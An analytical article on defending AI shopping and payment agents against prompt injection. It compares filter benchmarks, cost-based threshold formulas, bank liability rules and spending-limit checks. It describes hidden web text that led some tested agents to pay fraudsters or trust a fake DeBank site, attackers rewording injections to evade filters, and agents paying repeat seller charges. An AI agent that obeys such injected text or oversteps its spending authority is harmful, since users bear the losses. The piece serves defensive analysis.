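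The first question in each pair is a better measure of any general loss, since position can't explain a mistake there. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy fell from 68 per cent to 60 with StruQ and 55 with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from about 46 to about 30 with either defence. These drops are smaller than those on the second question but would still matter to a user. They may partly reflect the prompt's format, because the undefended models answered each question on its own.

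### Completed tasks on AgentDyn

Users are likely to notice an unfinished task sooner than a lost sentence. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filters on 60 tasks, divided equally between shopping, managing software on GitHub and daily life. In every task, the agent has to read at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shop's checkout might ask it to verify the account with a code from the user's email.

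The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the shopping tasks average 9.3. They also leave more for the agent to find out. By *AutoDojo*'s count, the user's request fully specifies only 18 of the 60 tasks, including 8 of the 20 shopping tasks. For the rest, the agent has to get a detail of an action, or the action itself, from the content it reads.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed with three filters. The attack results are for a fixed attack on GPT-4o.

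| Filter | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, under attack | GPT-4o, attack success | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 71.7% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 13.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% | 70.0% |

Protect AI's classifier and PIGuard stopped nearly all the attacks, but agents using either filter completed almost no tasks. Of the 20 shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11 without a filter, 10 with Prompt Guard 2, one with PIGuard and none with Protect AI. A better model doesn't help much, since it can't act on an instruction that the filter has removed.

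Prompt Guard 2 hardly reduced task completion when there was no attack. GPT-4o completed four more tasks with it than without, but the difference is probably due to chance. Under attack, GPT-4o's completion rate fell by almost two-thirds. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to Prompt Guard 2 discarding whole tool outputs, as it did in Dhouib and colleagues' test.

Treating false alarms as random can be misleading, as PIGuard's results show. A filter that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of tool outputs at random would interrupt about 13 per cent of tasks with seven outputs each. PIGuard cut the number of tasks GPT-4o completed by more than 80 per cent. To do that at random, it would have to flag about a fifth of all tool outputs. It seems more likely that it usually flags the one helpful instruction the task depends on. PIGuard is trained to tolerate common attack words, but that may not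 help with a checkout page that asks for a code, because the page contains a genuine instruction.

The same filter can cause far fewer failures on an easier benchmark. In Wang, Zou and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, PIGuard lowered task completion by only two points, but on AgentDyn it lowered the same agent's completion from 46.7 to 16.7 per cent. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, according to Li, Wen and colleagues, so a filter can block most outside instructions there without causing many failures.

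Even on one benchmark, the drop in task completion varies with the set-up. Wang, Zou and colleagues found that a version of Prompt Guard lowered completion on AgentDojo from 73 to 40 per cent, but Prompt Guard 2 caused no such drop when Dhouib and colleagues tested it with a different agent. Developers would need to measure the drop on their own agent's tasks, because a published figure may be off by 30 points or more.

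How much security a strict filter adds in return for the lost tasks depends on the model. Without a filter, AgentDyn's fixed attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9 per cent of cases, and attacks tailored to the scenarios succeeded in 3.0 per cent. Adding PIGuard to that agent would at most eliminate this small measured risk, but it would also eliminate more than 80 per cent of the completed tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models, so the true risk is higher. But Nasr and colleagues' revised attacks also got past PIGuard in many scenarios, so its benefit against a skilled attacker would be smaller than the table shows.

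AgentDyn is also small and artificial. Each task accounts for 1.7 percentage points, and every task contains a helpful instruction, which makes the benchmark unusually hard for filters that block instructions. The agents were told not to ask the user for confirmation, because they otherwise tended to stop when a site required a code, so the results don't account for the burden of interrupting people.

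The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of strictness, since each filter ran at a single setting. The closest thing to a direct test comes from Liu and colleagues, who retrained their own detector. At one setting, it made agents fail nearly all the AgentDyn tasks they would otherwise have completed. That result and PIGuard's both suggest that a detector can become very disruptive when it blocks most text that resembles an attack.

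Filters seem to cause considerably fewer failed tasks when they have more information. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested AgentWatcher, whose judge also receives the user's request and the proposed action, with GPT-4o on AgentDyn. They report that it reduced the fixed attack's success rate to zero while the agent completed 48.3 per cent of the 60 tasks, three fewer than with no defence. The researchers gave the judge an extra rule for AgentDyn alone, under which another person's private details don't count as an injection unless the text includes an instruction to misuse them. A developer would probably need to write similar rules for a new application, and could expect more tasks to fail until they did.

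## What can go wrong when the agent can spend money

A filter that stops a shopping agent from finishing its purchases could still be worth having if hijacked purchases were common or very expensive. There is little public evidence on either point. It includes a sizeable reported loss, some attempts on live websites and many more laboratory tests.

### Losses, attempts and laboratory tests

The reported loss involves Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an automated account that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on request. Tokens worth about $150,000 were reportedly transferred out through the two accounts. The value is approximate because the price of a small token can drop sharply when someone sells a lot of it. One case is not enough to estimate how often such losses happen.

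The best-described attempts are two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). Both used hidden text aimed at agents. On a fake software documentation site, the text was meant to get coding agents to pay 3 dollars in cryptocurrency for a worthless licence key. On a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, it was meant to get agents to treat the site as the real DeBank.

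No real user's agent is known to have paid either site. The only payments Mascellino reports happened in Zscaler's own tests. Some real payments may have gone unnoticed, since few people would investigate a missing $3. The documentation site also tried to scam human developers, so a payment into the attacker's wallet wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

Zscaler tested an agent on the sites with 26 language models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the false DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did so when it had the genuine site for comparison. The tests show that text already on the web can make some agents pay, but they don't measure the share of users at risk, which depends on how many people use each model with a wallet attached.

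Injection attempts will probably become more common. Criminals are developing tools for indirect injection, as Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026). Laboratory success rates can be high, as in Liu and colleagues' banking tests, but that agent ran on a cheap older model and handled no real money.

### Why a bad payment is worse than a bad answer

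A user can check a misleading summary before acting on it, but a payment takes effect immediately and may be impossible to undo. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) point out in *Agent Money Benchmark* that correcting the agent's answer does not reverse a payment that has settled on a blockchain.

Some payments are easier to reverse than others. A shopper can return an unwanted kettle or dispute a card charge, although the bank may reject the dispute. Some harms that involve no payment are also permanent. For example, an agent can't recall a bank statement it has emailed to a stranger. Whether a harm can be reversed therefore doesn't depend only on whether the agent made a payment.

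The agent pays with the user's card or login, which makes a fraudulent order hard to distinguish from a real one. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger that shops rarely verify a customer again after the first login, so they assume later orders come from the same person. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, adds that fraud controls rely on payment systems being predictable. An agent may buy different things in response to the same request, so an odd purchase is weaker evidence of fraud than it would be from a person with regular habits.

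In the agent loop, a payment is one tool call among many, and the software can execute it seconds after the agent reads a page containing injected instructions. Unless the product pauses for confirmation, as OpenAI says ChatGPT's agent does, the user may first learn of the purchase from the agent's final message or a card statement.

An attacker can also repeat a small theft many times. If 100,000 agents read a page like the false documentation site and 0.2 per cent of them pay 3 dollars each, the attacker collects 600 dollars from 200 people, none of whom has much reason to pursue such a small loss. Agents that only summarise could pass a misleading review to just as many people, but each reader would still have a chance to spot the problem before paying.

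### Losing money without an injection

An agent can also waste its user's money without a prompt injection. Chen and colleagues published a benchmark in November 2026 that tests how well agents spend money. They work for BlockRun, a payments company that runs the gateway they used to test the models, so their employer has a commercial interest in the subject.

In the payment part of the benchmark, an agent receives a small budget and a financial question, such as what the combined market value of two companies is. It has to choose sellers, buy the share prices and company filings it needs, and submit an expense report. The sellers are simulated, but the agent pays them in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Software then compares the payments with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's report.

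Chen and colleagues ran 12 models on 80 of these tasks. Nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. When a seller quoted more than its listed price, the agent accepted in 60 of 343. These two traps accounted for 79 per cent of the 141 successful scams.

The table shows the share of tasks that six of the models passed.

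| Model | Calculation and accounting | Buying data on a budget | Dishonest sellers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92.6% | 100% | 76.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.9% | 100% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% |

How well a model handled ordinary purchases did not reliably predict how it handled dishonest sellers. Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only 7 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers. When a seller asked for a repeat payment, it paid again all nine times, while Opus 5.5, from the same company, refused all nine times.

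The best models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors, although Argon and Fable 5.2 each accepted one wrong delivery. Much of the risk therefore comes from using a weaker model, which a developer might choose because it is cheaper.

A demand for a second payment is arguably an instruction from a stranger, so it overlaps somewhat with prompt injection. But honest sellers also ask for payment, and the agent's job includes deciding which requests to accept. A text filter would struggle to catch a repeat invoice, because the invoice can be identical to the first one. To catch it, the agent needs its own receipts and the seller's price list, and Chen and colleagues recommend checking both before every payment.

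The sums were tiny, and what counts as a failure is sometimes debatable. In one task, a seller wanted another 0.1 cents for a filing that the agent had already bought. Opus 5.5 refused and bought the filing elsewhere for 1 cent, bringing its total to 2.2 cents. Sonnet 5.5 paid the repeat charge and failed the task, though it spent only 1.3 cents in total. Paying twice cost less here, but an agent that made a habit of it would lose money to a seller who kept asking.

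The benchmark's headline estimate puts waste at $21.0 to $70.8 per $100 spent, depending on the model, but most of that money doesn't go to dishonest sellers. The estimate includes the cost of running the model and counts part of that cost as waste when a research answer loses marks. Research answers that lost marks account for $19.60 of the $21 attributed to Fable 5.2. A repeat charge of 0.1 cents can also make the whole cost of a payment task count as waste.

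Chen and colleagues ran each model only once per task, and all the simulated sellers shared one wallet. Their results are good evidence that some current models accept charges they could have checked, but weaker evidence about larger purchases, where a model might check more carefully.

### The six banks' warning

In September 2026, six banks published principles for agentic commerce, the industry's name for shopping through AI agents. The banks were Bank of America and Capital One in the US, NatWest in the UK, ING in the Netherlands, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB Bank in New Zealand, which Commonwealth Bank owns.

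International banks have warned that AI shopping agents raise the risk of scams, fraud and breaches of private data, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Two of the risks they named are specific to shopping agents. An agent might ask for a customer's card details and type them directly into websites, or steer the customer toward a payment method with weaker protections. The banks also reported that customers worry about agents buying the wrong thing or spending too much, and don't know who would help them if either happens.

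Reuters' account doesn't mention prompt injection, although a review containing injected instructions that lead to a fraudulent purchase would fall under scams. It also gives no figures for losses, so the warning is better evidence of what banks expect than of what has already happened to their customers.

The banks plan to discuss several proposals with policymakers. They want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, explain more clearly how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. They also want customers and shops to be free to choose among agent services, and they want those services to work with one another.

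The banks also want each transaction to carry a record of what the customer asked for, what authority they gave the agent, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). If the kettle agent spent 400 dollars after a request for a kettle under 40 dollars, this record would settle the dispute quickly. It would help much less if a false review had led the agent to buy a poor 38-dollar kettle.

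Banks also have commercial reasons to be cautious about agents. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, October 2026). Other payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology when the banks published their principles (Pizzolato, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, 2026). The risks are still real, but both pressures give banks a reason to want rules that slow their competitors down.

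### Who bears the loss

In the US, the customer often bears the loss when an agent makes an incorrect purchase, because banks tend to treat an agent's purchases as authorised. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that covers such purchases.

Several major US banks have told customers in writing that they are responsible if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked (Collins, 2026, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*). Citi changed its terms in November to treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even after a hack (Song, 2026, *Citibank: Customer Responsible Even if AI Agent Is Hacked*, a Korean news article). Under terms that broad, the customer would probably be responsible for a bad payment whether it came from a prompt injection or the agent's own error.

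Citi barred outside agents from logging in to accounts or making transactions, though customers could still share read-only data through some approved services. Bank of America was limiting agents' access while it worked out who was liable for the payments they authorise, and it wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account. Such rules are hard to enforce when an agent logs in with the customer's password. Banks have detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026).

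Bank terms that put AI agent losses on customers may not survive a challenge. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (December 2026).

US law protects customers mainly against payments they didn't authorise. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits their losses from unauthorised bank transfers, and the Truth in Lending Act does the same for credit cards. A user who gives an agent a card to buy a kettle hasn't authorised it to buy a licence key from a fraudster. Mastercard notes that a payment can be technically authorised without reflecting what the user intended.

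The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, sees possible gaps in how both laws apply to payments that an agent starts, but doesn't call for immediate new regulation. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF, 2026) argues instead that existing law can already assign liability, and that the missing part is reliable proof of what the user allowed the agent to do. GLEIF has an interest in that answer because it oversees a system of identifiers for companies. Still, better proof would help under either view, because a court can't decide whether an agent exceeded its authority without knowing what that authority was.

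Shops face the same uncertainty. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk decision-makers at UK online retailers. Many were preparing for customers' agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

A user could also try to recover the money from the agent's provider. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business terms and Anthropic's commercial terms, both from 2025, cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. A business that pays $200 a month could usually recover at most $2,400, however much its agent had lost. Claims also take time, and the evidence may be in logs that the provider controls.

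Hua and colleagues propose that providers set money aside to back specific promises, such as that the agent will never pay more than a fixed amount or pay a merchant outside an approved list. Software records the agent's tool calls, and an independent verifier checks the record when a user makes a claim. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives a fixed payout.

In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. That rose to 79.8 per cent when the agent's software recorded permissions and other relevant details in a structured form. The false-positive rate was about 7 per cent in both cases. The system can check only promises that software can test against the record. It could compensate a user whose agent exceeded a 40-dollar spending limit, but not a user whose agent stayed within the limit and bought a bad kettle.

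## The argument for a stricter threshold when payments are at stake

When the customer bears the loss, a hijacked payment can do far more harm than a lost kettle review, so a filter that weights the two errors equally probably has its threshold in the wrong place. Hermon and colleagues, who measured how much content defended models lose, also derived a formula for setting the threshold.

### The cost formula

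Suppose a filter has found a suspicious span of text, such as a sentence in a review, and can keep or drop it. The probability that the span is unsafe is α. C_sec is the average loss from keeping an unsafe span, and C_fid is the average loss from dropping a harmless one.

Keeping the span does harm only if it is unsafe, so the expected cost is α × C_sec. Dropping it does harm only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − α) × C_fid. Dropping is therefore cheaper when α × C_sec is greater than (1 − α) × C_fid, which rearranges to:

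α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Hermon and colleagues write that in translation "dropping content costs far more than preserving suspicious text", so the threshold is close to 1 and the system should keep almost everything. But "in an agent whose outputs trigger financial actions, a hijack costs far more", so the threshold is close to 0 and weak evidence is enough to drop the text.

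Suppose a lost span costs the user 2 dollars and a hijacked payment costs 400. The threshold is 2/402, or about 0.5 per cent. If the agent only writes summaries and a hijack costs 50 cents, the threshold is 2/2.50, or 80 per cent.

In the earlier example of 10,000 pages, 4.3 per cent of the filter's alarms were right. At that rate, ignoring an alarm from the paying agent costs 17.20 dollars on average and acting on it costs 1.91 dollars, so the user should accept 22 false alarms for each real one. For the summariser, ignoring an alarm costs about 2 cents, while acting on it still costs 1.91 dollars.

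The 4.3 per cent is an average over all the filter's alarms, but a developer deciding whether to tighten the threshold needs the figure for the extra alarms alone. In the earlier example of 100,000 pages and reviews, the stricter setting stops seven more attacks but also blocks 3,996 more harmless items, so only about 0.17 per cent of the extra alarms catch an attack. The stricter setting saves 2,800 dollars in hijacked payments and costs 7,992 dollars in lost text, which makes it a mistake even for the agent that makes payments. It would break even if each hijack cost about 1,140 dollars.

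### What goes into the two costs

The 400-dollar example assumes that every injection the agent reads leads to a bad payment. But the model may not follow the injection, or something may stop the payment, and either would lower the average loss. The harm from dropping text also varies, since losing a checkout page is worse than losing a review.

| Invented case | Loss from keeping an unsafe span | Loss from dropping a harmless span | Threshold | Act on an alarm that is right 4.3% of the time? |
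|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Hijack always costs 400 dollars | $400 | $2 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Spending limit of 40 dollars | $40 | $2 | 4.8% | No |
| Filter drops the checkout page | $400 | $20 | 4.8% | No |
| Agent only writes summaries | $0.50 | $2 | 80% | No |

The formula doesn't single out payments. An agent that can't pay but can email a bank statement to a stranger may also need a strict filter, while an agent that can spend only 5 dollars may not.

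### A filter's score is not a probability

The formula needs α, but a filter outputs a score. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 5 per cent of the texts that score 0.05 are attacks. Biswas (2026) tested the calibration of Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 in *Confidently Wrong*. He set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts, then used the same threshold on emails and tables with and without injections.

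The threshold for the larger Prompt Guard 2 was 0.004. A developer who treated the score as a probability and applied the 0.5 per cent rule would choose almost the same setting. At 0.004, the filter flagged 14.5 per cent of the clean documents and missed 69 per cent of injections that tried to change the form of the model's answer. Protect AI's classifier missed the same share of these injections and flagged 40 per cent of the clean documents.

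Biswas emphasises that when these filters miss an attack, they rate it as almost certainly safe. The test partly guarantees this finding, because a filter with a threshold of 0.004 misses only attacks that score below 0.004. The average over all the attacks, including those caught, is better evidence: Prompt Guard 2 gave the answer-changing injections a mean score of about 0.003.

Recalibration can help if the filter ranks attacks above harmless text. Biswas also tried a small general language model as a judge. It missed 80 per cent of the same injections at its fixed threshold, but its AUROC was 0.91, so a threshold chosen on similar documents would have caught many more. Protect AI's classifier had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, so changing its threshold would not fix the problem.

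*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* suggests temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's scores with a single constant fitted on held-out examples. The paper didn't test this, and it is unclear whether the adjustment would still work when the traffic changes. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) similarly warns that a jailbreak detector's threshold may meet a false-positive limit on curated prompts but exceed it on real ones.

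Even a developer with plenty of harmless traffic to test on doesn't know how common attacks are, and α depends heavily on that. The 4.3 per cent figure assumes that one page in 1,000 carries an injection. If the rate is one in 10,000, 0.45 per cent of the filter's alarms are correct. That is just below the 0.5 per cent threshold, so the user with 400 dollars at stake would do slightly better to ignore the alarms.

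### Attackers who lower the score

An attacker who can rewrite an injection can lower the score the filter gives it, as Nasr and colleagues did with their adaptive attacks. A stricter threshold then adds false positives without stopping that attacker.

In *FinHarness*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Prompt Guard 2 on attacks against agents that handle loans, insurance and similar business. The filter let through all 311 steps it scanned. They argue that a threshold below the default of 0.9 would only have added false positives, because Meta trained the filter on typical injection phrases, while these attacks relied on false documents and claims of authority.

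That is probably right for their attacks but too strong as a general rule. At Biswas's very low threshold, Prompt Guard 2 caught 78 per cent of injections containing scams or misinformation. The extra strictness improved security somewhat there, but it also led the filter to flag about one clean document in seven.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) uses a simulation to compare single and repeated attack attempts. Filtering and prompt marking together cut the success rate of a single attempt from 62.8 to 6.6 per cent, but an attacker with up to 25 attempts always succeeded. The simulation assumes that filters weaken as attempts accumulate, so the second result partly follows from that assumption. Adding these defences to a system that already checked the agent's actions lowered the single-attempt success rate to 0.3 per cent and reduced completion of harmless tasks by 4.5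 per cent. The added defences made no difference when the attacker already controlled the model.

A strict threshold is most useful against people who post crude injections and don't keep trying. A developer estimating its benefit should count only the losses from attacks it would stop, which may be a small part of the total if skilled attackers cause most of the damage.

### More choices than keep or drop

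Hermon and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have more than two options. An agent can ask the user, try an action in an isolated environment, give up some of its tools, or keep the text but treat it only as information. Each option takes time or effort, or leaves some risk.

Suppose a second check costs 2 cents and is always right. With 400 dollars at stake, sending a span to that check is better than keeping it whenever α exceeds 0.005 per cent, a hundredth of the threshold for dropping it. The first filter can then be very strict without losing much text.

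Second checks make mistakes in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the commands its coding agent proposes. The first stage errs on the side of blocking and flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviews the flagged actions and cuts the false positive rate to 0.4 per cent, but it also clears some dangerous ones. In a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the second stage raised the share of missed actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

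Anthropic also reduces the harm from each false positive. When its check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. Its filter for incoming text adds a warning but leaves the text in place. The agent can therefore still use an honest review that was flagged by mistake, though a real injection also stays in the prompt.

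### False alarms and ignored warnings

Sending doubtful cases to the user is safe only if the user reads the warning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably routine, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests.

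The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but the fall within sessions is still good evidence that frequent interruptions weaken attention.

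That fall in the catch rate can decide whether a warning is worth showing. If 4.3 per cent of warnings are right and each hijacked payment is 400 dollars, a warning saves 2.92 dollars on average when users catch 17 per cent of hijacked payments, and 86 cents when they catch 5 per cent. If each interruption takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the warning is worth showing at the 17 per cent rate but not after the rate falls to 5 per cent.

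Whether people approve a purchase depends on more than the number of warnings they see. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day that included purchases they hadn't requested. Some participants were asked to approve all 18 actions, some received 10 approval requests chosen by a model, and some set their own rules and received about 11 requests on average. The table shows how often participants approved two of the purchases when asked.

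| Unrequested purchase | Approve everything | Model chooses what to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airport lounge pass, $25 | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Travel insurance, $12 | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |

The people with the most requests approved the fewest of these purchases, the opposite of what you would expect from simple fatigue. Perhaps 18 requests are too few to cause fatigue, or people who had written rules felt that the system was already protecting them. The money wasn't real, and a lounge pass is more tempting than a stranger's fake invoice. But 31 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask" for spending, and many of them then approved spending they had never requested. Yan concludes that choosing "ask" only postpones the decision.

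Research on other alarms is also mixed. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, which causes many false alarms and leads operators to respond more slowly or less often. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving studies that found this effect and others that found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In its own experiment, people ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings.

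Some users respond by turning approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. A filter so strict that its user turns the requests off provides no protection, and the formula does not account for this.

### Strict filters, limited damage or stronger models

The case for strict filtering rests on the difference in costs, and a test by Jia and colleagues gives it some support. They ran LlamaFirewall, which combines Prompt Guard 2 with a language model that checks for steps unrelated to the agent's task. The model was set up to refer doubtful steps to a person. The test had no one to review them, so the researchers calculated the results both for treating every referral as advice and for treating every referral as a block.

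Blocking cut successful attacks from 40.2 to 5.6 per cent, but it also cut legitimate approvals from 50.5 to 26.2 per cent. If a successful attack costs 400 dollars and a wrongly refused customer costs 20, blocking is the better policy when more than about 3.4 per cent of cases are attacks. If each refusal costs only 2 dollars, that break-even share falls to 0.35 per cent. Blocking may therefore be reasonable for a lender facing frequent fraud but not for a shop whose agent is rarely attacked.

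The main argument for a strict threshold comes from a formula by Hermon and colleagues. They want defences that developers can adjust, however, and don't recommend a strict threshold for everyone. They also acknowledge that their experiments included no adaptive attacks.

The rival view is that filters will fail, so developers should limit what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI holds this view, as does *MATRA* (2026), which describes restricting an agent's tools and access as more effective than using detectors. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that detecting disguised instructions is an open-ended problem, whereas checking a transfer against a dollar limit has a definite answer. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) calls filters "at best a safety net".

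O'Reilly's article accepts that input filtering is necessary and that some judgments, such as whether an email is a scam, can't be made by a fixed rule. Limiting damage can also reduce fidelity. One method passes only structured data to the part of the system that can act, and Red Hat concedes that this sometimes removes context and makes the agent fail.

A third group expects stronger models to make strict filters less necessary. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 injection scenarios, some involving financial fraud, with ten attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, an average of 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's automatic review of actions switched on, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83 per cent.

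Multiplying the 400-dollar loss by these rates changes the threshold. For the Anthropic models, an injection that reaches the prompt costs 36 cents on average, so the threshold is about 85 per cent and a strict filter does more harm than good. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the threshold is 2.6 per cent without the automatic review and 7.9 per cent with it. Alarms that are right 4.3 per cent of the time are therefore worth acting on only for GPT-5.6 Sol without the review.

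The models may be less safe than these averages suggest. The testers optimised the attacks against an older Anthropic model, and an attacker who practised on the newer ones would probably succeed more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person does, but adds that using one isn't always feasible or cost-effective.

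All three positions fit the same formula, because a stronger model or a spending limit lowers C_sec, which raises the threshold. Strict filtering makes the most sense for an agent that runs on a cheap, easily fooled model and can make large, irreversible payments. It makes much less sense for a strong model with a $40 spending limit, where the filter would mainly remove honest reviews.

### Thresholds that vary with the action

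An agent can need both a lenient and a strict threshold in a single task. While an agent shopping for a kettle compares reviews, a false positive removes useful text, but no money is spent. When the agent is about to pay, a missed injection becomes expensive. With variable strictness, the software tightens the threshold whenever the agent has access to a payment tool, or only when it proposes a payment.

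The first version is simpler, but a shopping agent that has its payment tool throughout would have every review checked at the strict threshold. The second version has to deal with text the agent has already read, because an injection that passed the loose threshold is still in the prompt. The software could store each page's score and compare it with the stricter threshold just before the payment. A score that failed the stricter threshold would trigger a second check of the purchase, and the agent would keep all its reviews. If the strict threshold flags 2 per cent of clean pages, about a third of purchases based on 20 clean pages would need that check.

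SIEVE, a system by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SIEVE*, adjusts for risk when it decides whether to allow a tool call. It first draws up a plan from the user's request, and a call that matches the plan exactly goes ahead. Any other call gets a score:

score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × need + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how closely the agent's stated reason matches the request, need is a language model's estimate of whether the task requires the action, and source is the reliability of the information behind it. Risk is close to 0 for reading and higher for irreversible actions. SIEVE approves a call that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between.

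Suppose a call scores 0.8 for relevance, 0.9 for need and 0.5 for source. With a risk of 0, the total is 0.86 and the call goes ahead. With a risk of 1, the total is 0.76 and the user has to confirm. Risk can move the total by only 0.1, so it changes the outcome only in borderline cases. The formula's shift from 80 to 0.5 per cent is a much larger adjustment. Liang and colleagues say their score isn't a calibrated probability either.

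FinHarness, Jia and colleagues' system, checks actions more thoroughly as the risk grows. It gives each step a risk score that depends partly on the tool's permission level, from 0.10 for the lowest to 0.80 for the highest, and large amounts can raise the score. When the last five scores add up to more than 1.0, a stronger language model reviews the next action. For example, three lookups at 0.10 and a call at 0.80 add up to 1.10, which would trigger that review.

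The system cut successful attacks from 38.3 to 15.0 per cent, while legitimate approvals fell only from 41.1 to 39.3 per cent. Using the stronger model at every step cut attacks further, to 8.4 per cent, with approvals at 37.4 per cent, but required 646 calls to that model instead of 138. The variable version therefore saved a lot of computing but let through seven more of the 107 attacks, which could outweigh the savings if each one ends in a large transfer.

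Other designs use suspicion about text to decide how to handle the action that follows. *LivePI* (2026) passes a detector's findings to a second layer, which allows the tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends withholding or isolating retrieved documents that look too risky, or requiring human approval before the agent acts. Anthropic's auto mode applies its action check to web requests and calls to outside services, but not to tools that only read.

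*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that warnings use stronger wording or require an extra confirmation when an action is hard to undo. Reserving these warnings for such actions would also interrupt users less often, so they might pay more attention to the warnings that remain. A threshold tied only to payments would miss other harms, such as an agent leaking a bank statement through an ordinary web request before it reaches a checkout.

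## Checks on the transaction instead of the text

A payment check doesn't have to judge whether a review contains an injection. It needs the payee, the amount and a set of rules that the agent can't change. Suppose the kettle agent's user approves three shops, a limit of 40 dollars per purchase and a cap of 60 dollars a day. When the model produces a payment call, the software holds the call and applies the rules in order:

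1. If the payee isn't one of the three shops, refuse.
2. If the amount is over 40 dollars, refuse.
3. If the payment would bring the day's total above 60 dollars, refuse.
4. Otherwise, send the payment.

A 38-dollar kettle from an approved shop goes through. A 400-dollar kettle fails the second rule, and a second 38-dollar order on the same day fails the third, because it would bring the day's total to 76 dollars. After refusing a payment, the software can give the agent the reason so that the agent can look for another kettle. An attacker who rewords a review may change which payment the agent proposes, but the software still checks that payment against the same rules.

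### APort Vault's replayed attacks

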